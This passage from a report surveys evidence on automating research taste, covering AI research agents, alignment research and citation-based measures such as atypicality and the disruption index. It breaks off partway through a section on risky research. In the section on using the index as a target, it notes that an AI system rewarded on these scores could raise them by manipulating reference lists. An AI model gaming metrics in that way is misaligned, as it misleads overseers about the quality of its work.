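# Automating Research Taste: What the Science of Science Shows

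## What research taste is and how it can be studied

Research taste is judgment about which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Researchers have long used the phrase for a quality they notice in good colleagues and find hard to teach. The entry *Research Taste* on the online forum LessWrong calls it an intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls it judgment, and includes the choice of what to read. Under either definition, researchers need taste because they have more ideas than they have time and money to test.

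Research taste has two parts. Problem selection is choosing which question to pursue. Experimental taste is the ability to design experiments and interpret their results once the problem is given. Both are distinct from implementation, which means writing, debugging and running code.

Suppose a machine learning group trains language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. With a year and a fixed number of chips, the group could look for better training text, redesign the model, or try to find out why the model confidently gives wrong answers. Choosing among these is problem selection. The group will rarely learn from experiments inside one project that another would have been a better use of the year.

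*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark of experimental taste, which consists of decisions such as which experiment to run first and whether to repeat it. In one sample task, the researcher must pick 500 million tokens (word fragments) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts unseen text as well as possible. The pool holds 1.21 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu, yet all nine languages count equally in the score. A sensible first experiment applies no filter and gives each language an equal share, because later ideas need a baseline for comparison. Repeating that run with different random settings is also wise, because if chance alone moves the score by 0.02, a filter's gain of 0.01 in a single run is not evidence that it works.

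A good result on one part of research taste is weak evidence about the other. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Why choosing matters more now

AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now do a good deal of research work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, The Rundown AI reported in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people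 two to four hours.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that models at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the gain to AI itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate closely. The words "well defined" and "well specified" matter in both accounts because someone has to specify the tasks. OpenAI says that people there still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

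As research becomes easier to carry out, choosing which ideas to test becomes more important only if the number of ideas grows faster than the capacity to test them. If researchers could test every idea with almost no effort, taste would lose much of its value.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, provides the best evidence that this is happening. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which went back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and fewer said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Nearly half of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

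These are self-reports, and the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. The journalist Peter Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. A longer backlog could also mean more good ideas or just more ideas. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu told Gamble (2026) that the study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many deserve consideration. Either way, a laboratory with more plausible ideas than it can test has to choose among them. About half of the respondents also said that AI nudged their own work towards safer projects, which suggests that the tools already affect how people choose what to work on.

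Some scientists delegate part of the choice of what to study to ChatGPT. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to it. Scientists who were exploring research directions often asked the model to propose what to investigate. Those who were developing a specific question usually brought their own idea and asked the model to refine or criticise it.

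### Alignment research and the wish to automate it

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. In experimental work, a team might train a model to resist prompts written to trick it, then measure how often the tricks still work. Conceptual work includes figuring out what evidence would show that a system more capable than its overseers is honest with them. The case for automating alignment research rests mostly on speed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if AI labour greatly accelerates the building of capable systems while safety work still depends on scarce, slow human labour, the humans will probably not have enough time. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and one reason it gives is that the same system could work on alignment. But an automated alignment researcher needs a research direction,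 whether it chooses one itself or somebody chooses for it. A bad choice may waste computing power, and a line of work that looks productive but misses the real danger could also persuade people that an unsafe system is safe.

### Citations, correlations and base rates

Most of the evidence on how research succeeds comes from the science of science, the quantitative study of how research is done, based mainly on publication, citation and funding records. Large databases record which papers cite which across many decades and fields, so researchers can study what influential papers had in common when they appeared.

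Citation counts are highly skewed, with a few papers receiving most of the citations. Suppose that out of a hundred papers, ninety receive 5 citations each, nine receive 50 each, and one receives 2,100. The average is 30, but ninety of the papers fall below it, and the top paper has 70% of all the citations. A judge who ranked the other ninety-nine perfectly but overlooked that one would have missed most of the citations. Many studies therefore use logarithms or ranks instead of raw counts, or measure only whether a paper was in, say, the top 1% of its field and year.

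A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from -1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). If reviewers' scores correlate with later citations at r = 0.3, the scores account for r², or 9%, of the variation in citations. Selection can hide part of a correlation, an effect called range restriction. When a funder backs only the proposals its reviewers liked best, the scores of the funded proposals vary little, and the reviewers look worse at predicting success than they would across all the proposals.

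Studies of AI models more often report pairwise accuracy: how often a judge picks the better of two items, where guessing gives 50%. Correlation and pairwise accuracy are two views of the same ability. If the judge's scores and the outcomes jointly follow a bell curve (for citations, usually after taking logarithms), then for two items drawn at random

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a score of about 60%, and a correlation of 0.5 to about 67%. The formula doesn't hold when the experimenter picks the pairs instead of drawing them at random. It is easy to rank a famous paper above one that nobody cited, so a score of 80% on such pairs may reflect less skill than 60% on random ones.

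A base rate is the success rate expected from picking among the same candidates at random. Without it, an accuracy figure can mislead badly. Suppose 10 papers in 1,000 are breakthroughs. A judge who calls every paper ordinary is right 99% of the time but finds no breakthroughs. Another judge flags 9 of the 10 breakthroughs but also flags 99 of the 990 ordinary papers, so only one in twelve flagged papers is a breakthrough. That is still more than eight times the base rate of one in a hundred. Whether it is good enough depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

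A test of research taste can be prospective, with judgments made before the outcome exists, or retrospective, with judgments scored against outcomes already recorded. This timing matters as much as the score when interpreting the result. Retrospective tests take less work because the outcomes are already in a database, but knowledge of those outcomes can easily influence the judgments. An AI model may have read about a paper's success during training, and human judges may also know how a study turned out. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and the probability of being true. Some of the hypotheses came from their own papers, whose results they already knew, and others were written by AI. Records of past research also leave out most projects that people abandoned or never began, although anyone choosing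 a project has to compare those options too.

Prospective tests avoid the leak but require waiting for results, which may take an hour for a small computing experiment or a decade for a paper's influence. Some researchers shorten the wait by asking experts which proposals are good, as in TASTE, which tests AI models as judges of AI safety proposals. Such tests measure agreement with expert opinion, which may be wrong.

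### Three gaps

This evidence supports conclusions about AI systems that choose directions in alignment research only if citations reflect scientific value, findings about past science apply to a young field, and findings about human judges apply to AI judges.

Citations are a measurable proxy for the value of research. They carry information, since researchers tend to cite what they use. But a paper in a crowded field has more potential citers than an equally good one in a small field, users of a popular software tool often cite the paper that introduced it, and critics can add to the citation count of a mistaken claim. A negative result that saves other groups a wasted year may earn very few citations. Citations can even rise while the value they stand for falls. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes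 a case in which individual scientists gain while the range of science as a whole narrows. The mismatch could be worse in alignment, because much of the value lies in preventing failures, and citation databases don't record failures that never happened.

The published record consists mostly of mature sciences with settled methods and long citation histories, while alignment is a young field. Carlsmith notes that it has few examples of the work one would want an AI system to produce and few experts to give feedback, and that those experts disagree about which existing research is good. But Carlsmith thinks empirical alignment research looks much like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, so lessons from other fields should apply better to it. Conceptual work can be checked by little besides more human thought, so studies of what made papers in biology or physics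 succeed are less useful for it.

Findings about human judges do not automatically transfer to AI judges, even though both can fill in the same review form. A model has read far more than any reviewer, and may recognise a famous result that a person would have to reason about. Carlsmith observes that one often has good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research and not merely to earn a good evaluation, and that evidence is harder to get for an AI system. AI judges may also be less independent of one another. Averaging the scores of ten reviewers with different training tends to cancel their mistakes, because the mistakes partly differ, but ten copies of one model may all make the same mistake. The same problem arises when agents choose their own projects. Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, worries that agents looking for AI safety projects will duplicate one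 another's choices, and ran about 5,300 of them to find how to word advice so that they would open and follow it. AI judges also change fast. A ten-year-old study of grant reviewers probably still describes grant reviewers, but a result about a model from early 2025 may barely apply to its successor in late 2026.

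## How breakthrough papers are told apart from incremental ones

Anyone testing whether judges can pick breakthroughs in advance first has to decide which past papers were breakthroughs. Experts can do this for a few dozen papers but not for millions, and citation counts don't distinguish papers that replace older answers from papers that build on existing work. Lin, Li and Wu note in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) that Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which is the first kind, and a 1999 paper from the Human Genome Project, which is the second, have similarly high counts. Researchers have therefore looked for citation patterns that identify breakthroughs. The two main measures are atypicality, which depends on what a paper cites, and the disruption index, which depends on how later papers cite it.

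### Atypicality

Measures of atypicality are based on the theory that new ideas come from combining old ones. If that is right, a paper that draws on sources that researchers rarely combine should be more likely to contain something new. In 2013, Uzzi and colleagues measured how unusual a paper's combinations of sources were, using the journals in its reference list.

The calculation starts with pairs of journals. For each pair, one counts how often the two journals appear together in the reference lists of a large database, then shuffles the references at random and counts again. Repeating the shuffle gives an expected count and a standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance. The pair's score is

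z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation.

Suppose two journals would appear together 100 times by chance, with a standard deviation of 10. If they appear together 500 times, the z-score is 40 and the pairing is conventional. If they appear together only 30 times, the z-score is −7 and the pairing is unusual. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) gives an example from sociology, where the field's two leading journals make a conventional pair, while a sociology journal and *Physical Review Letters* make a novel one.

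A paper with 30 references contains 435 pairs of references, each with a z-score. The paper's atypicality is the 10th percentile of these scores, the value that separates the most unusual tenth of pairs from the rest. Because the measure uses the low end rather than the average, a few odd combinations count even when the other references are ordinary. Li and colleagues reverse the sign so that a higher score means a more unusual paper. On their scale, a score above zero means that at least a tenth of the pairs appear less often than expected by chance.

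Anyone can compute a paper's atypicality as soon as its reference list exists, but the measure has a mixed record at finding important work. Li and colleagues summarise two earlier results. Uzzi and colleagues found that papers with atypical pairs received more citations, especially when most of their references were conventional. Fontana and colleagues (2020) found that atypicality tracks how interdisciplinary a paper is but is a poor predictor of which papers win recognition such as a Nobel Prize.

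### The disruption index

Funk and Owen-Smith devised the disruption index in 2017 for patents, and Wu and colleagues applied it to scientific papers two years later. Some authors call it the CD index, for consolidation and disruption. To score a paper, one sorts later papers into three groups and counts each:

- Na is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- Nb is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
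- Nc is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The score is

D = (Na − Nb) / (Na + Nb + Nc),

which runs from −1 to 1. If later authors cite a paper without its references, they apparently no longer need the older work, and the score rises. If they cite the two together, the paper has probably extended the older work, and the score falls.

Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 120 cite only the references. The disruption score is then D = (60 − 20)/200 = 0.2. If another 200 papers cite the references but not the new paper, the last group grows to 320 and D halves to 0.1, even though the papers that cite the new one still use it in the same way.

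| Case | Na | Nb | Nc | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60 | 20 | 120 | 0.20 |
| Same, with more citations to the references | 60 | 20 | 320 | 0.10 |
| Mostly cited with its references | 20 | 60 | 120 | −0.20 |
| Same, with more citations to the references | 20 | 60 | 320 | −0.10 |
| Worked example, reference list missing from the database | 80 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

*What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023), a review of the index, explains the flaw shown in the third and fourth rows. Continued citation of the older work should count as evidence that the new paper did not displace it. A larger Nc correctly lowers positive scores, but it also raises negative scores towards zero, which makes the paper look less consolidating than it is.

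The last row matters even more. If a database holds no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so Nb and Nc are both zero. D then equals Na/Na, which is 1, the highest possible score, even if the paper has only one citation.

A little algebra shows what drives the score in ordinary cases:

D = [(Na − Nb)/(Na + Nb)] / [1 + Nc/(Na + Nb)].

The top half is the balance among papers that cite the new work, 0.5 in the worked example. The bottom half grows with the popularity of the references relative to the new paper, and is 2.5 in the example. Lin and colleagues found that the single most-cited reference receives about 40% of all citations to a paper's references, so the bottom half depends mainly on that one reference. Among 22 million papers with at least ten citations, the median paper's most-cited reference had 119 times as many citations as the paper itself.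 Only about 1% of papers have more citations than their most-cited reference. Most scores are therefore very close to zero.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the index measures relative innovation, meaning how far a paper has displaced its best-known predecessor, as light bulbs displaced candles. A high score therefore depends partly on having a weak predecessor, which explains some odd scores among famous papers. Watson and Crick's paper scores 0.96, and its most-cited reference is Pauling and Corey's mistaken triple-helix model, which has only 118 citations in the dataset. The 1983 paper that introduced simulated annealing, a widely used optimisation method, has nearly four times as many citations as Watson and Crick's but scores only 0.29. Its most-cited reference, the 1953 paper behind the Metropolis algorithm, is about as popular as the 1983 paper.

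### How well the scores match expert judgment

The main evidence for the index comes from a survey that Wu and colleagues ran in 2019. Twenty scientists at ten institutions in five countries made 190 nominations of papers from their own fields that had either disrupted or consolidated science. The disruptive papers averaged 0.21, which is in the top 1% of all papers, and the consolidating ones averaged −0.011. The index separated the two groups with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.83. This is a pairwise accuracy, since in a randomly drawn pair of one disruptive and one consolidating nominee, the disruptive one has the higher score about 83% of the time.

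The 83% figure probably won't hold elsewhere, because scientists asked for examples of disruption name clear ones, and these scientists already knew how each paper had turned out. The famous papers add little evidence, because the samples are tiny and include only celebrated successes. The ten most-nominated breakthroughs average 0.58. Nine landmark papers that the editors of *Nature* chose for the journal's 150th anniversary range from 0.08, for a 1958 frog-cloning experiment, to 0.96, for Watson and Crick's paper, which is on both lists. These scores suggest that breakthroughs tend to score high, but they don't show how many high-scoring papers are breakthroughs. The highest-scoring 1% of 41 million papers would be 410,000 papers, and few people would call most of them breakthroughs.

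Leibel and Bornmann compare several larger tests that use Nobel Prizes, and the results conflict. Wu and colleagues found that 877 prize-winning papers averaged 0.10, which put them in the top 2% of papers from the same period. Wei and colleagues (2020) matched 557 prize-winning papers with 557 others from the same journal issues and found practically no difference (0.236 against 0.239). In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that prize-winning papers scored about 0.07 higher than papers from the same journals and years. Also in 2023, S. Wang and colleagues compared 268 papers by winners of the Nobel Prize or the Lasker Award, a medical prize, with papers that had similar citation counts and the same number of authors. The prize winners' papers scored lower, if anything.

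Leibel and Bornmann attribute much of the conflict to the choice of field, publication years and citation window. They trust the two 2023 studies more than the earlier ones because very old papers often lack recorded references. But those two studies disagree, possibly because only S. Wang and colleagues compared papers with similar citation counts. If the index adds little once citations are equal, part of its apparent success with prize-winning papers may come from how often they are cited.

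The index does somewhat better on milestone papers chosen by physics journals. In Bornmann and Tekles (2021), 39 milestones in *Physical Review Letters* scored 0.15 higher than similar papers from a pool of more than 44,000. The gap widened to 0.24 with a variant that counts later papers only if they cite at least five of the original paper's references. Plain citation counts separated the groups far more sharply. The gap in log citations was about 22 times its standard error, compared with roughly two times for the standard index and four for the variant.

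Deng and Zeng (2023) also compared physics milestones with review articles, which summarise existing work and so should rank at the opposite end from milestones. By the standard index, the milestones ranked at the 64th percentile on average and the reviews at the 65th. When Deng and Zeng left out the most-cited 3% of references, the milestones rose to the 93rd percentile and the reviews stayed where they were.

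These repairs help, but no variant works best in every field. The five-reference variant worked well for physics milestones, but it gave prize-winning biomedical papers significantly lower scores than their matched comparisons. In *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*, the science journalist 王 (2026) describes a newer variant called persistent disruption, which checks whether later work has in turn displaced high-scoring papers. Sam Arts, a researcher at KU Leuven, cautioned that survival in a citation network is not the same as lasting intellectual influence.

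The index may be least informative where ideas matter more than tools. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarises a reassessment by Newig and colleagues, who argue that in the social sciences a high score usually reflects relabelled ideas, missing citations, or subfields that ignore one another. Conceptual alignment research could have the same problem. The field is young and has few settled terms, so an author who renames an old idea may get citations that would otherwise have gone to earlier versions of it.

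### Novel papers are seldom the disruptive ones

In a study of 41 million journal articles, Li and colleagues found that average disruption falls as atypicality rises, in every broad field, period and team size they examined. This is evidence against the view that breakthroughs come mainly from unusual combinations. They argue that a new idea displaces an old one by doing the same job better, and that a combination of distant ideas seldom does the same job as any of its parts. For example, a microwave oven with a television in the door would be new, but it would replace neither appliance.

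Alan Turing's 1936 paper "On Computable Numbers", which laid the foundation for computer science, is their leading example. It has seven references, all to mainstream work in logic and mathematics, including Gödel's incompleteness theorems and two recent papers by Alonzo Church. Turing took up a question that every logician of the time knew and answered it with an imaginary machine. The paper has an atypicality of −13.75, which is conventional, and a disruption score of 0.71.

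However, the label "conventional" depends on drawing the line at zero. In the same study, Li and colleagues report average scores of about −40 and −48 for two groups of highly cited papers. Turing's references were therefore conventional compared with random pairs of journals, but less so than those of the average highly cited paper. The other famous breakthroughs are also inconclusive, since five of the nine with an atypicality score are above zero and four are below. Watts and Strogatz's 1998 paper on "small-world" networks scores very high on both measures.

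Li and colleagues checked whether the correlation between atypicality and disruption only reflects differences between scientists, since some may prefer to read widely and others to attack central problems. They compared two versions of 2,461 works, such as a conference paper and a later journal article, about two and a half years apart. Disruption tended to fall when the references became more atypical between versions. On their fitted line, a 50-point rise in atypicality goes with a drop of about 0.045 in disruption.

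This comparison rules out differences between authors, but not the effect of reference-list length on the score. Revised papers often have longer reference lists; one went from 11 references to 47. Adding references can only move citing papers from Na to Nb, which lowers a positive score even if the idea is the same. Li and colleagues did repeat the main analysis with a measure of the distance between the references' subject areas, which makes it less likely that the overall correlation is merely an effect of how atypicality counts journals.

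The safest conclusion is that novelty and disruption are different. A system that generates research ideas by joining distant literatures would probably produce more atypical papers, but this evidence gives no reason to expect them to be more disruptive. A correlation over millions of papers can have many exceptions, so it doesn't justify rejecting a particular project because it combines two fields.

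### The dispute over declining disruption

The most famous finding made with the index is that science has become less disruptive. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported this in *Nature* in 2023, after scoring 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, average scores for papers fell by around 90%, to values near zero. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) note that the Trump administration cites the study in its plan to restructure American research funding.

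Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the decline to missing references. A bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 from the original study's histograms, though the papers remained in the analysis. In SciSciNet, a comparable open database, 97% of papers with that score had no recorded references, and the share of such papers shrank over time. Holst and colleagues checked 100 of them and found that 93 did cite earlier work. On this account, the measured decline mostly reflects better record-keeping.

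*Nature* published a version of the critique on 12 August 2026, about three years after the team first submitted it. In the milder published title, dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. The team's university, VUB in Brussels, still quotes team leader Vincent Ginis as saying that almost the entire decline disappears after correction.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in the same issue. In a preprint of the reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), they removed every paper without references from the critics' database, and average disruption still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also ran the critics' statistical model, which accounts for papers without references, on their own original data. The predicted score fell by 0.082, nearly as much as the difference between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

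Park and colleagues also objected to the critics' data. About a fifth of the sample that they could match to another database was not research, and included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers the critics had opened, 48 were also in Web of Science, the subscription database behind the original study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. Park and colleagues also objected to deleting every paper without references, because some, such as Dennis Gabor's paper on holography, are real breakthroughs.

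Both sides may be partly right. Missing references could explain most of the original drop and still leave a smaller, statistically significant one. That remaining drop can look small or large depending on the units. Because most scores are close to zero, a small change in score makes a large difference in rank. By Park and colleagues' own figures, an increase of 0.082 would move a median paper to the 93rd percentile.

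Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, raise a problem that would remain even if every record were perfect. Citation inflation is the growth in total citations as more papers appear and reference lists get longer. A later paper with 50 references instead of 15 is more likely to cite one of the older works that the scored paper relied on. Nb and Nc therefore grow, and the average score falls even if new ideas displace old ones as often as before. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, their reanalysis suggests that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015.

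Researchers can test for such effects by shuffling the citations at random while keeping the number each paper gives and receives. Any trend that survives comes from the structure of the network, not from researchers' choices. Holst and colleagues found almost the same decline in the shuffled network as in the real one. Park and colleagues answered that shuffling leaves Nc practically unchanged, so the standard index is bound to show a similar trend in both. Using a variant without Nc, they found a decline in the real network but not in the shuffled one. This is probably their best evidence that the decline isn't purely mechanical, although it still relies on citations.

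The evidence for patents is even less settled. In *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) found many citations missing at both ends of the original data. When they corrected this, disruption increased in several fields connected with information technology, according to an earlier version of *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*.

INSEAD, the business school where Park works, counts more than 100 independent studies that found a decline. Many of them use the same index or the same few databases, so they are not fully independent, but some rely on text or economic data instead of citations. A falling average would not mean that there are fewer breakthroughs. Li and colleagues count about as many highly disruptive papers per year now as in the 1960s, within a far larger literature. Curry and Waltman decline to say who is right, and point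 out that outsiders can't easily check because the original authors were not allowed to share the Web of Science records.

### Using the index as a target

Specialists with access to millions of records argued for three years over whether an average had really changed, because the answer depended on how they treated blank reference lists. If errors like these don't cancel out across 45 million papers, the score of any single paper is even less reliable for training or rewarding a system for good research taste.

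The problem gets worse when someone tries to raise the score on purpose. Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, quotes the science writer Nicola Jones on Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The easiest way to raise the score is to leave a famous predecessor out of the references. Liu and colleagues (2023), whose work Leibel and Bornmann review, recalculated one paper's score after deleting only a single highly cited reference, and the score rose from −0.541 to −0.176.

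Atypicality is even easier to manipulate. Adding two references from journals unrelated to the subject to a paper that already has 30 creates 61 new pairs out of 496, or 12%, which is enough to determine the 10th percentile. An AI system that wrote its own papers and was rewarded for novelty or disruption could find both tricks without doing better research.

Even an honest pursuit of disruption would neglect valuable work. The Human Genome Project paper scores −0.017, which marks it as consolidating, and careful replications and improvements to existing methods will usually score as consolidating too. In alignment research, a thorough test of a safety technique already in use may be worth more than a replacement for it. Funk, who helped invent the index, told Jones that citation measures are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure", namely ideas and knowledge.

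The most serious limit of a disruption score is the time it takes to settle. The score depends entirely on later papers and keeps changing as those papers appear. Bornmann and Tekles (2019) followed four well-known papers in physics and chemistry. One score settled quickly, another took five years, and two had still not settled after 15. They recommend waiting at least three years before using a score, but even five can be too short. Lin and colleagues report that the link between small teams and disruption reverses when the citation window grows from five years to more than ten. Some important papers also go unnoticed for a decade or longer.

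A researcher choosing between two projects can already compute the atypicality of each reading list, though this may be of limited use. Neither project has a disruption score yet, and the one the researcher turns down will never get one, so the disruption index can't be used to choose between them. Researchers can still use it to label past papers, with all the errors described above, and then look for features that were visible beforehand and were associated with high scores.

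## Which conditions go with breakthroughs

### Team size

Research leaders choose a team's size before the work starts, so a reliable link between team size and breakthroughs would be useful. The best-known evidence comes from a study of more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), the preprint of a 2019 *Nature* paper. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Ten-person teams were 50% more likely to produce a highly cited paper, but seldom produced a highly disruptive one.

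Small teams may take on different kinds of work, which could explain the effect. To check, Wu and colleagues compared papers that the same scientist had written in teams of different sizes, and adjusted for subject matter. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained, so lasting differences between scientists can't fully explain it. But a scientist might still save certain kinds of projects for small teams.

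Reference lists are a more serious problem, because larger teams cite more papers and longer lists distort the disruption score. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* measures this distortion with articles from PNAS, a journal that published some papers in a longer, online-only format between 2011 and 2015. The longer articles averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for the others, but had similar team sizes and citation counts. Their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference.

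Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli then reanalysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015. Papers with 25 authors scored 0.26 standard deviations below solo papers before adjustment for the number of references and citations, and 0.05 above them after it. The adjusted estimate turns positive at about eight authors, but at nine it is still statistically indistinguishable from zero. After adjustment, papers with 25 authors score 0.09 standard deviations higher than papers with two. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random paper from the larger team would outscore one from the smaller team about 52.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues had reported percentile ranks, which make such small differences look large. The adjustment is debatable because large teams may cause both the longer reference lists and the extra citations, in which case holding these fixed removes part of the effect of team size.

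Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the small-team advantage reverses. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those in solo papers, then recalculated the scores. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations over two years or thirty. But the deletions may favour large teams, because a solo paper keeps all its references, while a large team's paper may lose one that later authors cite alongside it, which raises its score.

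They also propose a new measure that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. Across 47 million papers, the score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The measure also separates celebrated papers from ordinary ones far better than the standard index. On six lists of prizes and milestones, its AUC is between 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.26 to 0.79 for the standard index.

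Part of this success probably comes from popularity. Suppose 95% of the papers citing a work ignore one of its references, which has 100 citations in total. If the work has 1,000 citations, its score against that reference is (950 − 50)/(950 + 50 + 50), or 0.86. If it has only 20, the score is (19 − 1)/(19 + 1 + 99), or 0.15, even though the same share of citing papers ignore the reference. Celebrated papers have many citations, and papers by large teams have more than average, so both results could follow from citation counts. Huang and Xie do not interpret the link with team size as causal.

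Whether a larger team helps or hurts thus depends on the measure, so team size gives little reason to choose one project over another. It gives even less in AI research, because Wu and colleagues found exceptions to their pattern in fields such as computer science, where researchers publish mostly in conference proceedings, which their database left out.

### Unusual combinations and outsiders

Uzzi and colleagues found that, among 17.9 million papers, those with a few unusual pairings in an otherwise conventional reference list were about twice as likely as average to be highly cited. *International Research Collaboration* (2018) explains the theory that new findings come from combining a deep understanding of established work with a new idea. It also summarises a 2015 study of 9.2 million interdisciplinary papers, in which the statistically rare pairings of journals attracted the most citations.

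Neither result shows that adding an unusual source makes a paper better. A paper that connects two fields can draw citations from both, and able scientists may both read widely and write good papers. Unusual combinations also have more variable results, so many can fail even when their average is higher.

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, studied surprise in nearly 20 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. Their statistical model learned from earlier papers which keywords and cited journals tend to occur together, and predicted the next year's combinations. They counted a paper as surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. Nearly half of the biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords and journals reached the top 10% by citations for their year, about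 five times the base rate. Surprising journals alone were associated with a fourfold increase in the chance of reaching the top 10%, and surprising keywords alone with a twofold increase.

They also compared three possible sources of surprising papers: scientists with varied careers, teams with varied members, and what they call expeditions, in which scientists publish in a field far from their own. Expeditions were the strongest predictor. The most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. Among patents, however, expeditions had no significant link with hits.

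The main weakness is that Shi and Evans could observe only the expeditions that ended in a publication. A distant field's journals may reject most outsiders and accept only those with unusually strong results. Suppose that 80 of every 100 ordinary projects are published and 10% of those become hits, for a total of eight. If 35% of outsiders' publications become hits, outsiders need only 23 publications per 100 attempts to do equally well. If they publish fewer than 23, an expedition is less likely to produce a hit than an ordinary project, even though the published record makes it look much better. Nobody knows how many outsiders' attempts are actually published. *Adapting to LLMs* (2025) cites work in which very large changes of direction lowered impact, and notes that outsiders struggle to get recognition. Shi and Evans call for experiments to test whether expeditions cause advances.

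Papers that won a Nobel Prize in medicine combined surprising keywords but drew on a less surprising mix of journals than average. Shi and Evans suggest that this is because disciplines award prizes for work their own members recognise, while citations can come from anyone. A system trained to predict prizes would therefore score outsiders' work lower than one trained to predict citations.

### New methods and new theories

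In citation records, new methods look more disruptive than new theories. Leahey and colleagues (2023) studied 2,540 papers whose authors had written essays about them for the series *Citation Classics*. Papers that introduced methods were more disruptive than the baseline, and those that introduced theories were less disruptive.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on 48,626 papers with at least 500 citations each, and used a language model to sort them by abstract. Methods averaged 0.032 on the disruption index, compared with 0.013 for theories. After adjustment for field, decade and team size, the gap was 0.018, or about five percentile points. The combinations of sources that theories drew on were slightly more unusual, by about one percentile point.

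One explanation is that a method can replace another that does the same job, while a theory usually joins a continuing debate. Another is that people cite the two differently. A biologist who uses a statistical test cites the paper that introduced it but has no reason to cite the earlier work that paper built on. The paper then scores as disruptive even if the test was a small improvement on its predecessor. Shi and Evans give the example of a program for searching protein and DNA databases. The paper's keywords ranked in only the 15th percentile for surprise, yet it is one of the 15 most cited papers of all time.

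Both studies also start from famous papers, so they compare successful methods with successful theories and leave out the many methods that nobody adopted. Successful theories last longer than successful methods. When Li and colleagues compared the 5,000 most-cited theories of one decade with those of the next, the overlap in 2024 was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.46 for methods. Five percentile points are therefore a poor reason for a research group to turn down a promising theoretical project, and a worse one in alignment, where researchers still disagree about what the problems are.

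### Risky choices

Whether risky research is worthwhile depends on how often it fails, which publication records don't show. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) worked out how low the failure rate would have to be. They used 6.5 million biomedical abstracts to build a network in which two chemicals are linked if they appear in the same paper. A paper that only revisits known links is a "repeat", one that links known chemicals for the first time is "new", and one that introduces a chemical not yet in the network is a "jump".

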